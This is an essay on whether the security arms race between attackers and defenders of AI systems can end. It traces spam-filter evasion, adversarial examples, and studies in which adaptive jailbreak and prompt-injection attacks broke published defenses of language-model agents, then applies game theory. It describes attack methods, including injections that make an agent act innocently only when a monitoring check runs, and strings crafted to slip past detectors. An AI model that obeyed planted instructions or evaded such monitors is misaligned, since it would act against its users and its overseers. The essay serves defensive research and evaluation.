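# Can the Arms Race Between Attackers and Defenders of AI Systems Be Escaped?

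## What is a security arms race, and what would count as escaping it?

In computer security, an arms race is a cycle in which each side changes its method in response to the other's last change. An attacker finds an input that gets past a defense, the defender blocks it, and the attacker alters the input until it gets through again. Machine-learning systems, which learn their rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them, have been part of such cycles for about twenty years. The first were spam filters and malware detectors, and they now also include chatbots and assistants that read documents and send messages on someone's behalf. AI input security means protecting an AI system against inputs crafted to make it misbehave. It doesn't cover stolen passwords or bribed employees.

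Whether the cycle can end depends partly on what counts as an end. Spam is a good first example because the contest is old enough to show what happened after each side thought it had won.

### Spam filtering, move by move

A simple text filter gives each word a weight and blocks a message if the weights of its words add up to more than a threshold. A spammer can easily lower the total by misspelling the words that count against him, since the filter has no weight for the misspellings, or by adding words common in ordinary mail. A human reader still understands the message just as well. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of changing "cheap" to "che4p". The designer then retrains the filter on the new messages, "che4p" becomes a spam word too, and the spammer picks another spelling.

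Spammers next put the whole message in an image, which a text filter could not read. The trick dates to at least January 2003, when John Graham-Cumming made it the first entry in his public catalogue of spammers' methods, although Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date it to 2005. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *The rise and rise of image-based spam*, says spammers turned to images in earnest once filters had become good at catching disguised text. He cites figures from the mail-security firm IronPort that put images at 1% of spam in June 2005 and 16% a year later. *Filtering Image Spam with Near-Duplicate Detection* reports that the share rose from 10% to 35% during 2006. The figures differ, but both sources show an increase.

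Defenders responded with hashes and with optical character recognition (OCR), software that extracts text from pictures. A hash is a short code computed from a file. It lets a filter recognise a known spam image with very little computation, but changing one pixel changes the hash. OCR was effective for only a little longer. *Fighting image spam* (Edge, 2006) described an OCR add-on for SpamAssassin, a free spam filter, which compared the words it found in images with a blacklist. Spammers were already misspelling words inside the images, so the developers added approximate matching. Spammers then reportedly put a light "snow" of random dots behind the text, which disrupted the OCR but left the text easy for people to read. The developers began removing small particles from images before scanning them.

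The exchange continued through 2006. Spammers cut an image into random rectangles and used the email's formatting code to reassemble it on screen. They also sent animations in which frames of noise flashed by in milliseconds, while the frame containing the message stayed up for minutes. Filter authors could find the message by looking for the frame with the longest display time, so spammers scattered its pixels across two transparent frames, neither readable alone. According to Graham-Cumming, the OCR add-on's developers soon made it merge the frames before scanning.

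Some spammers used fonts so contorted that OCR failed on them, but this trick disappeared without defenders having to counter it. Human readers struggled with the fonts too, and Graham-Cumming supposes that the messages didn't sell anything. The developer of the OCR add-on made the same point in a comment under Edge's article, writing that a spam image is still an advertisement and that every disguise makes it less appealing. He also expected spammers always to find a way around his detection methods. Spammers had many options, but they were limited to messages that a customer would read and act on.

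Researchers next trained classifiers that could tell spam images from photographs by their low-level visual features, without reading any text. By then image spam was declining. It had peaked at around 40% of all spam, and Kaspersky (2012), in *Wham, Spam, Thank You Ma’am*, put its share at 6–7%.

Sources disagree about why image spam declined, and the explanation directly affects what would count as escape. Biggio and colleagues think that filters may have played a part but note that images also took spammers more time and bandwidth. Kaspersky gives filters hardly any credit. He says they still caught text better than images and bandwidth had become plentiful, but spammers now sent most of their mail through botnets (networks of hijacked computers), and sending huge amounts of simple text was more profitable than crafting clever images. His company sold an image-spam filter, so he had good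 reason to credit filters, which makes his account somewhat more believable, though it is still one vendor's interpretation of a trend.

### Answering the last attack, or anticipating the next

Nearly everything the filter authors did in that story was reactive. Biggio and colleagues describe the reactive cycle as two repeating steps. First, the adversary studies the existing classifier and manipulates his data to evade it. Then the designer studies the new attack samples and updates the classifier, either by retraining it or by adding features that expose the new trick. The weakness of this cycle is that the defender learns of each attack only after being hit by it.

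In the proactive cycle, before releasing a system, the designer works out which attacks are most relevant, simulates them, adds countermeasures where they seem necessary, and repeats the exercise on the new design. Biggio and colleagues favour this approach. They think it reasonable to expect that it will delay each step of the reactive arms race, because the attacker has to spend more time, skill and resources to find the next hole, but they don't measure the delay. The approach doesn't account for aspects of the adversary that are unknown or that change. In a footnote, they concede that a purely reactive learner can compete with a proactive one in certain abstract models.

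Image spam also suggests that anticipating an attack is easier than getting people to adopt a defense early. Graham-Cumming reports that SpamAssassin's users had been discussing optical character recognition (OCR) since 2002. The OCR add-ons arrived in 2006, when image spam was already common. OCR is slow and takes a lot of computing power, and few people will accept that burden to stop an attack that has hardly begun.

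To simulate an attacker, a designer needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, what he knows, what he can do and what resources he has. Biggio and Roli set out the first three in detail. The attacker might want to slip past a detector, make the system useless for its legitimate users, or extract private information from it. His knowledge ranges from everything (the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and its learned parameters) down to little more than the system's purpose. Even with little knowledge, he can collect similar data, train a substitute classifier and craft inputs that fool it, and those inputs often fool the real target too. The threat model also states whether he can tamper with the training data or only with later inputs, and what limits his changes. For example, altered malware still has to run, and altered spam still has to be legible. His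 resources matter because some attacks might need a million attempts, which only some attackers can make.

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs with knowledge of the defense it has to beat. In 2006, Edge noticed that newer image spam avoided SpamAssassin's existing rules against it. He suspected that spammers were running their drafts through the filter, which anyone could download, and editing them until they passed. Testing a defense only against old attacks doesn't show whether it can withstand adaptive ones, which is one reason so many published defenses of AI systems have failed soon after publication.

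### Who attacks whom

Three kinds of crafted input matter for present AI systems. For a defender, the important difference between them is who sends the input and who is harmed by it, rather than the technique used.

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a model misclassifies it. For example, if someone changes the pixels in a photograph of a cat by amounts too small for a person to notice, an image classifier may label it a toaster. Many researchers date the subject to 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues showed that deep neural networks fail in this way. Biggio and Roli object that Dalvi and colleagues had already shown in 2004 that a few careful changes to an email could fool a linear spam filter (one that adds up weights, as above) while leaving the email readable. By that account, an email altered to say "che4p" is also an adversarial example.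 In these attacks, whoever supplies the input is attacking whoever relies on the label.

A *jailbreak* is an input by which a user gets a model to produce what its developer has forbidden, so the attacker is the user. Suppose a publisher offers a chatbot that discusses its detective novels and forbids it to name the murderer. A reader asks it to play a character who has finished the book, and gets the name. Showing him a warning or asking him to confirm his request would be pointless, because nobody has deceived him. He probably has an account, which the publisher can watch or close, but he sees every answer and can rephrase and try again.

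In *prompt injection*, a third party plants instructions in content that a model will read, turning the model against the intent of its user or developer. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a restaurant's reviews, one of which tells AI assistants to write in rhyme, and get a rhyming summary back. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, stress that processing such a document can expose the system to attack even though the user's request was benign. The attack works because current models take in instructions and data as one stream of text. Rhyme is harmless, but an agent, an AI system that acts through tools such as email or a browser, could follow a planted instruction to forward somebody's mail. Because the user is on the defender's side, asking them to confirm an action can help. Banning the attacker may not be possible,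 since the attacker may not have an account.

The spam filter and the assistant also differ in their attack surface, the set of inputs and channels through which someone can attack a system. The spam filter's attack surface was incoming email. Majumdar and Chavan describe how an attack on an assistant can depend on the wording of the prompt, the conversation before it, the documents the system retrieves, and the tools and permissions it has. This surface grows as the product improves. For example, models that accept very long inputs turned out to be vulnerable to *many-shot jailbreaking*, in which the attacker fills the input with demonstrations that steer the model towards forbidden behaviour. These demonstrations would not have fit within a short input limit.

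### Four kinds of escape, and a lull

Escaping an arms race can mean any of four things: the attack becomes impossible, it stops being worth trying, the contest settles at a tolerable level of loss, or the defender leaves the contest.

Impossibility is the strongest of these, but a claim of impossibility must specify what has become impossible. Early image spam loaded its pictures from remote websites. When mail programs began blocking remote images by default, that method died out, but the contest continued because spammers attached the pictures to the message instead. Majumdar and Chavan draw a related distinction in their mathematical model of testing and repair. If the attack surface keeps growing, a diligent defender may eventually block every individual attack, yet some attack is still open at every moment. A system would be safe to rely on today only if no attack worked today, and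 eventually fixing each attack doesn't guarantee that.

Defenders deter an attack by making its cost exceed the attacker's expected gain. This doesn't require a perfect defense, and if Kaspersky is right about image spam, it may require very little defense, since the images often still got through. But the spammers he describes went back to sending text, which left recipients hardly better off. Making one method unprofitable helps the defender only if what the attacker does instead is less harmful or easier to stop.

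Attackers may keep changing their methods even after a contest has settled. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) counts about 7.6 billion phishing emails (messages that try to trick people into giving up passwords or money) from April to June, down from 8.3 billion the previous quarter. The total changed by less than a tenth, while the most common file type in one class of these attacks changed repeatedly over the same six months. Counting new methods would suggest a contest out of control, which is why we should measure losses instead. Microsoft's figures cover only the attacks it detected and don't measure losses, so they can't establish that losses from email attacks have reached a tolerable level.

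A defender can always leave the arms race by giving up whatever the attacker was exploiting, but then loses its legitimate uses too. Readers of Edge's article argued about this. One wanted everybody to accept only plain-text mail, so that sending pictures would be pointless. Another wanted to replace public email addresses with web forms. The reply was that spammers would use the forms too, and that a business has to leave some channel open to strangers or it will find no customers.

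In a lull, which is different from all four, attempts fall off but the attacker's abilities and incentives stay the same. Image spam had almost stopped by the summer of 2007, and IBM's *The Return of Image Spam* recalls that "the game seemed to be over", but it was back in December 2013. According to IBM, the spammers of 2006 and 2007 had seemed more careful to randomise their images. Defenders revive old methods too. Kaspersky wrote in 2012 that full OCR had never taken off in spam filters because it used too much computing power, but *VBSF* (2025) proposes rendering each email as an image and running OCR on it to catch text that spammers hide in the formatting code.

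Hiding a message in a picture is again a common trick, now with QR codes, which carry malicious links past scanners that look for text. A quiet month can be misleading. By Microsoft's count, QR-code phishing fell by 35% in January 2026, to 7.6 million attacks, then rose to 18.7 million in March and fell to 8.3 million by June. The later fall plausibly came from an operation in early March, when Microsoft and partners including Europol disrupted Tycoon2FA, a service that rents out phishing tools. By June, traffic linked to the service was 92% below its average for the second half of 2025, and nothing of similar size had replaced it. Meanwhile, malicious calls over Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program, rose to nearly ten times their mid-2025 level, though it is unclear from the figures whether the same people had switched methods. The disruption made phishing harder for some attackers,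 and if it stays harder, the operation may turn out to have been a deterrent. But attacks could also fall for a quarter while the attackers were only rebuilding.

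## How have defenses of AI systems fared so far?

The longest record of attempts to defend AI systems comes from image classifiers. An attacker who has a copy of a classifier can calculate its gradient, which shows whether making each pixel slightly lighter or darker would make a wrong answer more likely. The attacker changes every pixel slightly in the direction that favors a wrong answer, recalculates the gradient, and repeats until the classifier's label changes. By 2018 researchers were routinely testing new defenses against this method, and many seemed to withstand it.

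*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Their inventors had claimed that the defenses held even against an attacker with full access to the model. Seven of the nine relied on depriving the attacker of a useful gradient. Some passed the image through a processing step that has no usable gradient, and others altered the image at random, so that the attacker got a different gradient each time. Athalye and colleagues replaced the processing steps with smooth approximations when calculating the gradient (in the simplest case, they treated the step as if it did nothing). For the random alterations, they averaged the gradient over many draws. With these and similar techniques, they defeated six of the seven defenses completely and the seventh partly.

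The other two defenses used versions of adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples and trains the model to classify them correctly. The stronger one still labelled 47% of the altered images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, and its inventors' claims held up. That accuracy is too low to rely on, since a normal classifier labels about 95% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, but it is better than the 0% to which four of the broken defenses had fallen.

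After that, researchers began testing their own defenses with adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that hardly any did so in 2017 and about a third in 2018, but nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still broke all thirteen defenses they examined, almost all of which had come with an adaptive test. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones in the original papers. When they contacted the inventors, all the groups agreed that the new attacks worked except one, which didn't reply. Inventors can evidently test a defense in good faith and still miss the attack that breaks it. In these papers, they had commonly reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without working out how to adapt it to their own.

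### Twelve defenses of language models

Research on language models then repeated much of this history. Many researchers who proposed defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection went back to testing them on static attack sets, which are fixed lists of attacks that had worked on some earlier model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), later published at USENIX Security 2026, was written by a group that included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It retested twelve such defenses with adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, whereas most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

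Three of the defenses only change the prompt. For example, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after any text from outside, so that the model still follows it. Three others train the model on examples of attacks. Four use a separate detector to block inputs or outputs that look like an attack. The remaining two, Data Sentinel and MELON, run a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails, the text has probably hijacked it.

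All four attack methods repeatedly propose inputs, score how close each came to success, keep the best, and use them to produce the next batch.

- In the gradient method, a program calculates which changes of wording to try, much as with images. Nasr and colleagues consider it unreliable on text and used it against only one defense.
- In reinforcement learning, an attacking language model receives a score for each input it writes, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to score higher.
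- In the search method, a language model rewrites the best inputs found so far, with the target's replies as feedback, for up to 800 queries per task.
- The last method was a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which over 500 people tried to write working injections by hand.

For each defense, the researchers picked the methods they thought most likely to break it. Reinforcement learning succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO, a prompt-based defense against jailbreaks, and in every case against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, which both rely on training. The search method succeeded in 96% of tasks against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, compared with a reported 2% on the static version of the same benchmark. Against Data Sentinel, the target performed the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense.

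The other seven defenses can be added to any model, so the researchers tested each one on several. The table gives their results for two models on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office chores while reading content that may contain planted instructions. "Static" is the success rate of a fixed attack that comes with the benchmark. "Search" is the share of attacked tasks in which the search method found at least one input that worked. "Work done" is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed.

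| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro: static | search | work done | GPT-5 Mini: static | search | work done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Spotlighting (prompt) | 28% | 99% | 75% | 0% | 47% | 76% |
| Prompt sandwiching (prompt) | 21% | 95% | 73% | 0% | 69% | 75% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 39% | 0% | 81% | 42% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 39% | 0% | 49% | 54% |
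| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 72% | 0% | 75% | 77% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 59% | 0% | 56% | 61% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 58% | 0% | 71% | 66% |

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, most of the defenses made little difference to a persistent attacker. PIGuard brought the attack success rate down to 71%, but it also cut the agent's useful work nearly in half. GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack, and some defenses seem to have helped it. Spotlighting, which marks the trusted text and tells the model to pay extra attention to it, lowered the rate from 75% to 47% without reducing the agent's useful work. Nasr and colleagues write that the prompt-based defenses add no robustness, which fits their results for Gemini better than the Spotlighting result for GPT-5 Mini. They also believe that a bigger search would achieve high success rates against GPT-5 Mini. That's plausible,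 since their search made only one run at each task, but it is still a prediction.

The contestants beat every challenge. The researchers could compare people with the search method on 29 combinations of task, model and defense. At least one person succeeded on each, while the search succeeded on 69%. But this compares the combined results of many people with a single run of the search. Only three people attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

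A defense that somebody broke may also still have been hard to break. With one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro behind MELON, 0.4% of the contestants' submissions worked, compared with 11.1% without MELON. Such rates are weak evidence, though, because they depend on who happened to be trying. With PromptGuard in front of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, the success rate rose from 9.3% to 23.8%, and it's hard to see how the detector could have caused that.

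### Why static tests mislead

The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even when the model had no added defense, so a defense that did nothing would have had a perfect 0% attack success rate.

One reason is that attacks found by trial and error on one model often fail on another. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, recorded 62 successful attacks on three leading models and replayed each three times against all three. The replays succeeded in 67% of trials against the model originally attacked and in 12% against the other two. Testing this year's model with attacks that worked on last year's can therefore make it look safer than it is. Developers can make the results even more misleading by training a defense on the same kind of attack they later use to test it.

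The other reason is that an adaptive attacker can target the defense itself. MELON, for example, runs the agent twice, and in the second run it replaces the user's request with a harmless request to summarise what the agent has read. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction must have come from the content, and MELON flags it. Without a description of MELON, the search method of Nasr and colleagues succeeded in 76% of tasks against it on Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. When they gave the attacking model a description, it soon wrote injections that told the agent to behave innocently whenever its task was to summarise, and the success rate rose to 95%.

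*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) had already found the same pattern in eight defenses of agents. The researchers used gradient methods to compute a string of characters that, when added to a planted instruction, makes the agent more likely to obey it. Such strings usually look like gibberish, so one of the defenses blocks text that a language model finds very improbable. This filter caught 65% of the ordinary strings, but only 1% once the researchers computed strings that also had to read like plausible text. They used a similar method against a detector trained to recognise injections, computing strings that also had to make the detector answer "harmless". Its detection rate fell from 61% to 1% for one of the two agents and to 10% for the other.

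The attacks succeeded against each of the eight defenses in more than half of 100 test cases. With no defense and without the computed strings, one agent had obeyed the planted instructions in 56% of cases and the other in 9%. The test conditions favored the attackers, because the agents ran on two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B, and Zhan and colleagues assumed full access to the models, the defenses and the prompts. They tested each defense separately and acknowledge that a combination might be stronger. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks also got past combinations of detectors.

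*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) gives two explanations for the gap between static and adaptive results. First, many defenses judge incoming text without checking whether the action it leads to serves the user's task, so an attacker only has to make the text look ordinary. Second, trained defenses are brittle if their training examples cover too few attack strategies. The second explanation fits the history of image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of altered images failed but training on freshly generated ones partly worked. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes how OpenAI has since trained a model on attacks from a strong automated attacker.

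### Attackers who can try again

Even an attack written for a particular defense may fail the first time. In their main experiment, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, Jain and colleagues measured how much repeated attempts help the attacker. They wrote 21 scenarios in which a model has a job to do and a rule to follow, such as reviewing a paper fairly or not revealing a password. Another model attacks it for up to 15 rounds, reading each reply before trying again. The defending model has no memory of earlier rounds. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in a total of 945 contests.

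In the first round, the attacker won 0% of contests against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. By the fifteenth round, those shares had risen to 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, respectively. The conference's page lists slightly higher figures, from 8.3% to 19.0%. The shares were still rising at that point, so the final figures depend on when the researchers chose to stop.

The attackers were learning from earlier attempts, not just getting lucky. On three of the scenarios, an attacking model that could see its earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while one that had the same number of attempts but couldn't see the earlier ones won none. In a separate test, letting the defending model remember earlier rounds also helped, cutting the attacker's wins from 31 to 17 out of 54. But the defender's memory is of limited use against someone who can open a new session, as a jailbreaker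 usually can.

These rates are much lower than those of Nasr and colleagues, even though the models had no special defense. This may be because the attackers got 15 attempts instead of hundreds, and because the attacking models sometimes refused to write an attack, which a criminal wouldn't do. Two of the three models, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, are also newer than those that Nasr and colleagues attacked. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the scenarios differ from AgentDojo's and the defending models had no real tools.

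The averages also hide large differences between models. In a follow-up with 60 contests per model, attackers got the secret password from Opus 38 times, from GPT-5.4 14 times and from Gemini 12 times. They never got Opus to accept a paper by forging authority, but they succeeded 47 times with Gemini. Jain and colleagues then added a paragraph telling the models to trust the original task over later additions that contradict it. Across the three models, attackers' wins fell from 13 of 45 to none in the forged-authority scenario but stayed at 18 of 45 in the password scenario. The researchers didn't test an attacker who knew about the paragraph.

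### Will every defense fail?

The simplest reason to doubt that every defense will fail is that the researchers chose which ones to attack. This matters less for the earlier studies. Athalye and colleagues examined every ICLR 2018 defense that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access, except two with mathematical guarantees. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defenses that illustrate different ideas, but they published the results for all thirteen, so they can't have left out any they failed to break. Nasr and colleagues chose defenses to cover a wide range of techniques, which is sensible but doesn't produce a random sample.

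More importantly, Nasr and colleagues left out defenses that make an agent plan its actions before it reads any outside content, so that the content can't change the plan. They skipped these defenses, including one called CaMeL, because their attacks were guaranteed to fail in most of the scenarios they had selected. They add that such defenses suit a limited set of tasks and make the agent noticeably less useful. That may well be true, but the twelve defenses they broke did not include the ones most likely to survive.

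A defense can also be worth having even if it counts as broken. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with ample computing power and say they aren't studying how hard each defense is to break. Their search needed a median of 13 queries per success against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro and 110 against GPT-5 Mini behind MELON. Both count as breaks, but the number of queries needed could matter a great deal to a real attacker. Assuming a strong attacker is standard practice in security and is right for testing whether attacks are impossible. It is much less useful for judging whether attacks are worthwhile or the losses tolerable.

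Researchers may also have stronger incentives to break defenses than to build them. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) argues that an attack paper needs to show only one failure, often under favourable conditions, whereas reviewers expect a defense to hold across many models and against attackers who adapt. Zhang classified the papers cited in 16 surveys of AI security and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defenses, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. At security conferences, the ratio is 2.1 to 1.

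The count is weak evidence for the argument because it depends heavily on which surveys it includes. One survey about a single class of attack cites 172 attack papers and 5 defense papers, while a survey about certified defenses (those with a mathematical guarantee) cites 19 attack papers and 162 defense papers. At NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the conferences from which Tramèr and colleagues took their thirteen defenses, defense papers slightly outnumber attack papers. Zhang notes that he is measuring what surveys cite, not everything researchers produce. Still, his point about unequal standards seems right, and one form of the problem is that somebody who spends a month failing to break a defense will probably not write a paper about it. If this happens often, the published record makes defenses look worse than they are, though nobody seems to know how often it does.

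There is also a theoretical argument for pessimism. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that a language model has no reliable way to tell instructions from data within its single stream of text, so no amount of training or filtering can guarantee that it will ignore a planted instruction. They note that this doesn't show that such defenses always fail. The argument also applies only to defenses that depend on a model recognising the attack.

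### Defenses that have held up so far

Narisetty and colleagues tested a defense that doesn't depend on this. Progent runs outside the model, checks each action an agent attempts against a set of rules, and blocks any the rules don't allow. Its inventors had tested it mostly against static attacks, plus some adaptive ones of their own. In the independent test, which used AgentDojo and a small open model, Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An adaptive attack written by hand with knowledge of Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time.

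This is encouraging, but the last figure is weaker evidence than it looks. An attacker who knows the defense can always fall back on the static attack, so a good adaptive attack should do at least as well. Here it did slightly worse, which suggests that the adaptive attack was weak. Narisetty and colleagues used a single template, didn't optimise it automatically, and call the result one small data point. They also say that nobody has yet given this class of defenses the kind of systematic outside testing that Nasr and colleagues did on other defenses.

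A larger test also favours checks outside the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defense configurations with over 20,000 attacks from an attacker that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds. The attacker tried to extract secrets that the developers had placed in the model's instructions. It eventually broke every defense that relied on the model to guard itself. Only a filter in ordinary program code, which checked each response before the user saw it, let no secrets through, in 15,000 attacks. A filter suits this task because the developer knows beforehand what must not get out. It would be much harder to write one that recognises every harmful email an agent might send.

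No defense that works through the model has clearly held up. *PISmith* (2026) used a model trained by reinforcement learning to attack eight defenses against prompt injection. None of the eight both resisted adaptive attacks and left the system highly useful for ordinary work. New defenses continue to appear, such as the filter in *MINE* (2026), which removes suspicious passages from documents. When its developers attacked it with full knowledge of how it works, they succeeded in 4.8% of cases on one dataset and 23.2% on another. Given how the thirteen self-tested image defenses turned out, an outside test would be much stronger evidence.

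Leading models have also become harder for people to attack, even without added defenses. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind write in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that researchers have learned little from static attacks since mid-2025, and that human testers may be approaching their limits too, especially on Google's own Gemini models. They then built a more capable automated attacker, which could reliably trick even models that had looked robust on public benchmarks. It tried to induce random, harmless actions, so that a model couldn't pass the test just by recognising a crime. Using such an attack to steal would be harder, because the instructions would more often look like theft.

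## Does game theory say the contest must go on forever?

Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. It can show why two sides that each respond sensibly keep changing their methods, and what conditions would let them stop.

### Two filters and two attacks

Suppose a defender can run filter A or filter B, and an attacker can send attack a or attack b. The table gives invented attack success rates, meaning the share of attempts that get through.

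| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Attack b | 0.6 | 0.2 |

If the defender runs A, the attacker does best with b, which succeeds 60% of the time. The defender then switches to B and cuts the rate to 20%. The attacker switches to a and gets 90%, the defender returns to A and cuts the rate to 10%, and the attacker goes back to b. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing alone. None of the four pairs in the table is an equilibrium, so if each side always makes the best reply to the other's last move, they will repeat this cycle forever.

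The cycle depends on the numbers in the table. Suppose the defender replaced B with a filter C that let through 5% of attack a and 30% of attack b. C is better than A against both attacks, so the defender would run C, the attacker would use b, and neither would have a reason to change. The original table produces a cycle because each filter is better than the other against one of the attacks.

A defender who must commit openly to A or B should pick A, because the attacker's best attack succeeds with probability 0.6 against A and 0.9 against B. She can do better with a mixed strategy, choosing between them at random with fixed probabilities. If she runs A with probability p, attack a succeeds with probability 0.1p + 0.9(1 − p) and attack b with probability 0.6p + 0.2(1 − p). The attacker will use whichever attack is more likely to succeed, so she does best by making the two probabilities equal.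 That happens at p = 7/12, where both attacks succeed with probability 0.433.

The attacker can also mix his attacks. If he uses attack a one third of the time, he succeeds with probability 0.433 whichever filter he meets. Neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, so this pair of mixed strategies is an equilibrium. The result doesn't depend on who commits to their probabilities first. Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, trace this to John von Neumann's minimax theorem, which covers two-player games in which one side's gain is always the other's loss.

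The defender can therefore reveal the figure 7/12, but must keep secret which filter will check the next message. An attacker who knew the filter each time would send b against A and a against B, and would succeed 72.5% of the time, which is worse for the defender than always running A.

The defender does best if she moves second. If she sees which attack is coming before she picks a filter, the attacker can do no better than b, and she loses only 0.2. With the same two filters, she loses 0.6, 0.433 or 0.2, depending on who commits first and what the other side can see.

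This also shows how much speed helps. If both sides of the original cycle take equally long to respond, the four success rates average 0.45, which is slightly worse for the defender than mixing. If she responds twice as fast as the attacker, the average falls to 0.35. But she keeps this advantage only while the attacker keeps following the cycle, because he can switch to mixing, which guarantees him 0.433.

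Mixing ends the cycle, but 43% of attacks still get through, and it protects less against an attacker who can try again. If the defender picks a filter at random for each message and the attempts are independent, an attacker who needs only one success has an 82% chance of succeeding within three tries.

### The same game with image classifiers

Hamm and Mehra (2017), in *Machine vs Machine*, ran such a cycle for 80 rounds. They trained a neural network to read MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and attacked it with a one-step version of the gradient method, which shifts every pixel once by a fixed amount. They then retrained it on an equal mix of clean and altered digits, attacked the retrained network, and so on.

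In one version, each pixel could shift by a tenth of the range from black to white. The first attack raised the error rate from 2.6% to 93.3%. Retraining cut it to 1.1%, but a new attack on the retrained network caused 81.6% errors. As in the two-filter table, the second retraining of this real classifier protected it against the second attack (1.0% errors) but made it vulnerable again to the first, which now caused 90.4% errors.

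The swings got smaller over time. After 80 rounds, a new attack caused an error rate of 13.1%, and the first attack caused 8.7%. With a pixel shift twice as large, the classifier from round 80 still misread 68.8% of digits altered by the first attack.

Hamm and Mehra wanted the defender to stop reacting to the last attack. They treated the contest as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other sees that choice before responding, because attackers can often find out how a classifier works. They then trained a classifier to minimise the worst error that an attacker who knows it could cause, partly by penalising sensitivity to small changes in the input. In tests with the smaller of two pixel shifts, none of the attacks they list caused an error rate above 8.5%.

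That result held only for attacks of the same kind. When the researchers trained a second neural network to produce the alterations, it caused error rates of 95.6% in their best classifier and 100% in the one from round 80. They could also train against this new attacker, and on MNIST the resulting classifier resisted both kinds of attack fairly well. But on the CIFAR-10 pictures, the older kind of attack still worked very well against a classifier trained to resist the newer kind. Hamm and Mehra suspect that a trade-off like this is inevitable, because training against a very large class of attacks is too hard and training against a small one leaves the classifier vulnerable to the others.

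A proof by Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, explains why the defender's position keeps shifting. It treats a classifier as a boundary that divides possible images into two classes. The attacker can move each image only a short distance, so he takes the images of one class that lie near the boundary and moves them just across it. The strip they came from now contains only images of the other class. The defender's best reply is to change the label of that strip, and the attacker then needs a different attack. Pinot and colleagues prove that this game has no equilibrium in fixed choices as long as the attacker incurs some small penalty for altering an image. Without that penalty, he may push every image towards the boundary whether or not it helps, and an uninteresting equilibrium can then exist.

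They conclude that no fixed classifier can withstand every attack. But the theorem doesn't establish how much a good fixed classifier must lose, and Filter A was still the best fixed choice in the table even though it was not part of any equilibrium.

Pinot and colleagues also prove that a random mixture can always beat a single classifier in the worst case. The defender finds the best attack on her classifier, adds a second classifier that best counters that attack, and chooses between the two at random. The mixture is open to more attacks than either classifier alone, but many of them work only part of the time. In their toy example, an attacker can fool the original classifier on eight points. Adversarial training prevents five of these attacks but creates four new ones, leaving seven. Mixing the two classifiers equally makes six of the old attacks succeed only half the time and adds three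 new ones that also succeed half the time. The other two old attacks still always succeed, so the average is 6.5.

They left open whether an equilibrium exists when both sides may choose at random. In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) show that approximate equilibria always exist. These are pairs of mixed strategies from which neither side can gain more than a tiny amount by changing alone. So the contest over adversarial examples has a resting point in theory, but it is much less clear that anyone has built a classifier that gets near it.

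Mixing classifiers has worked poorly in practice. Pinot and colleagues mixed two classifiers and reported that the mixture labelled 55% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. They used adaptive attacks that took the exact probabilities into account. But *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) found that standard attacks on a random choice among classifiers may miss adversarial examples that exist. Under an attack designed for such mixtures, they were more vulnerable than a single adversarially trained classifier. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) has since worked out conditions under which mixing does help.

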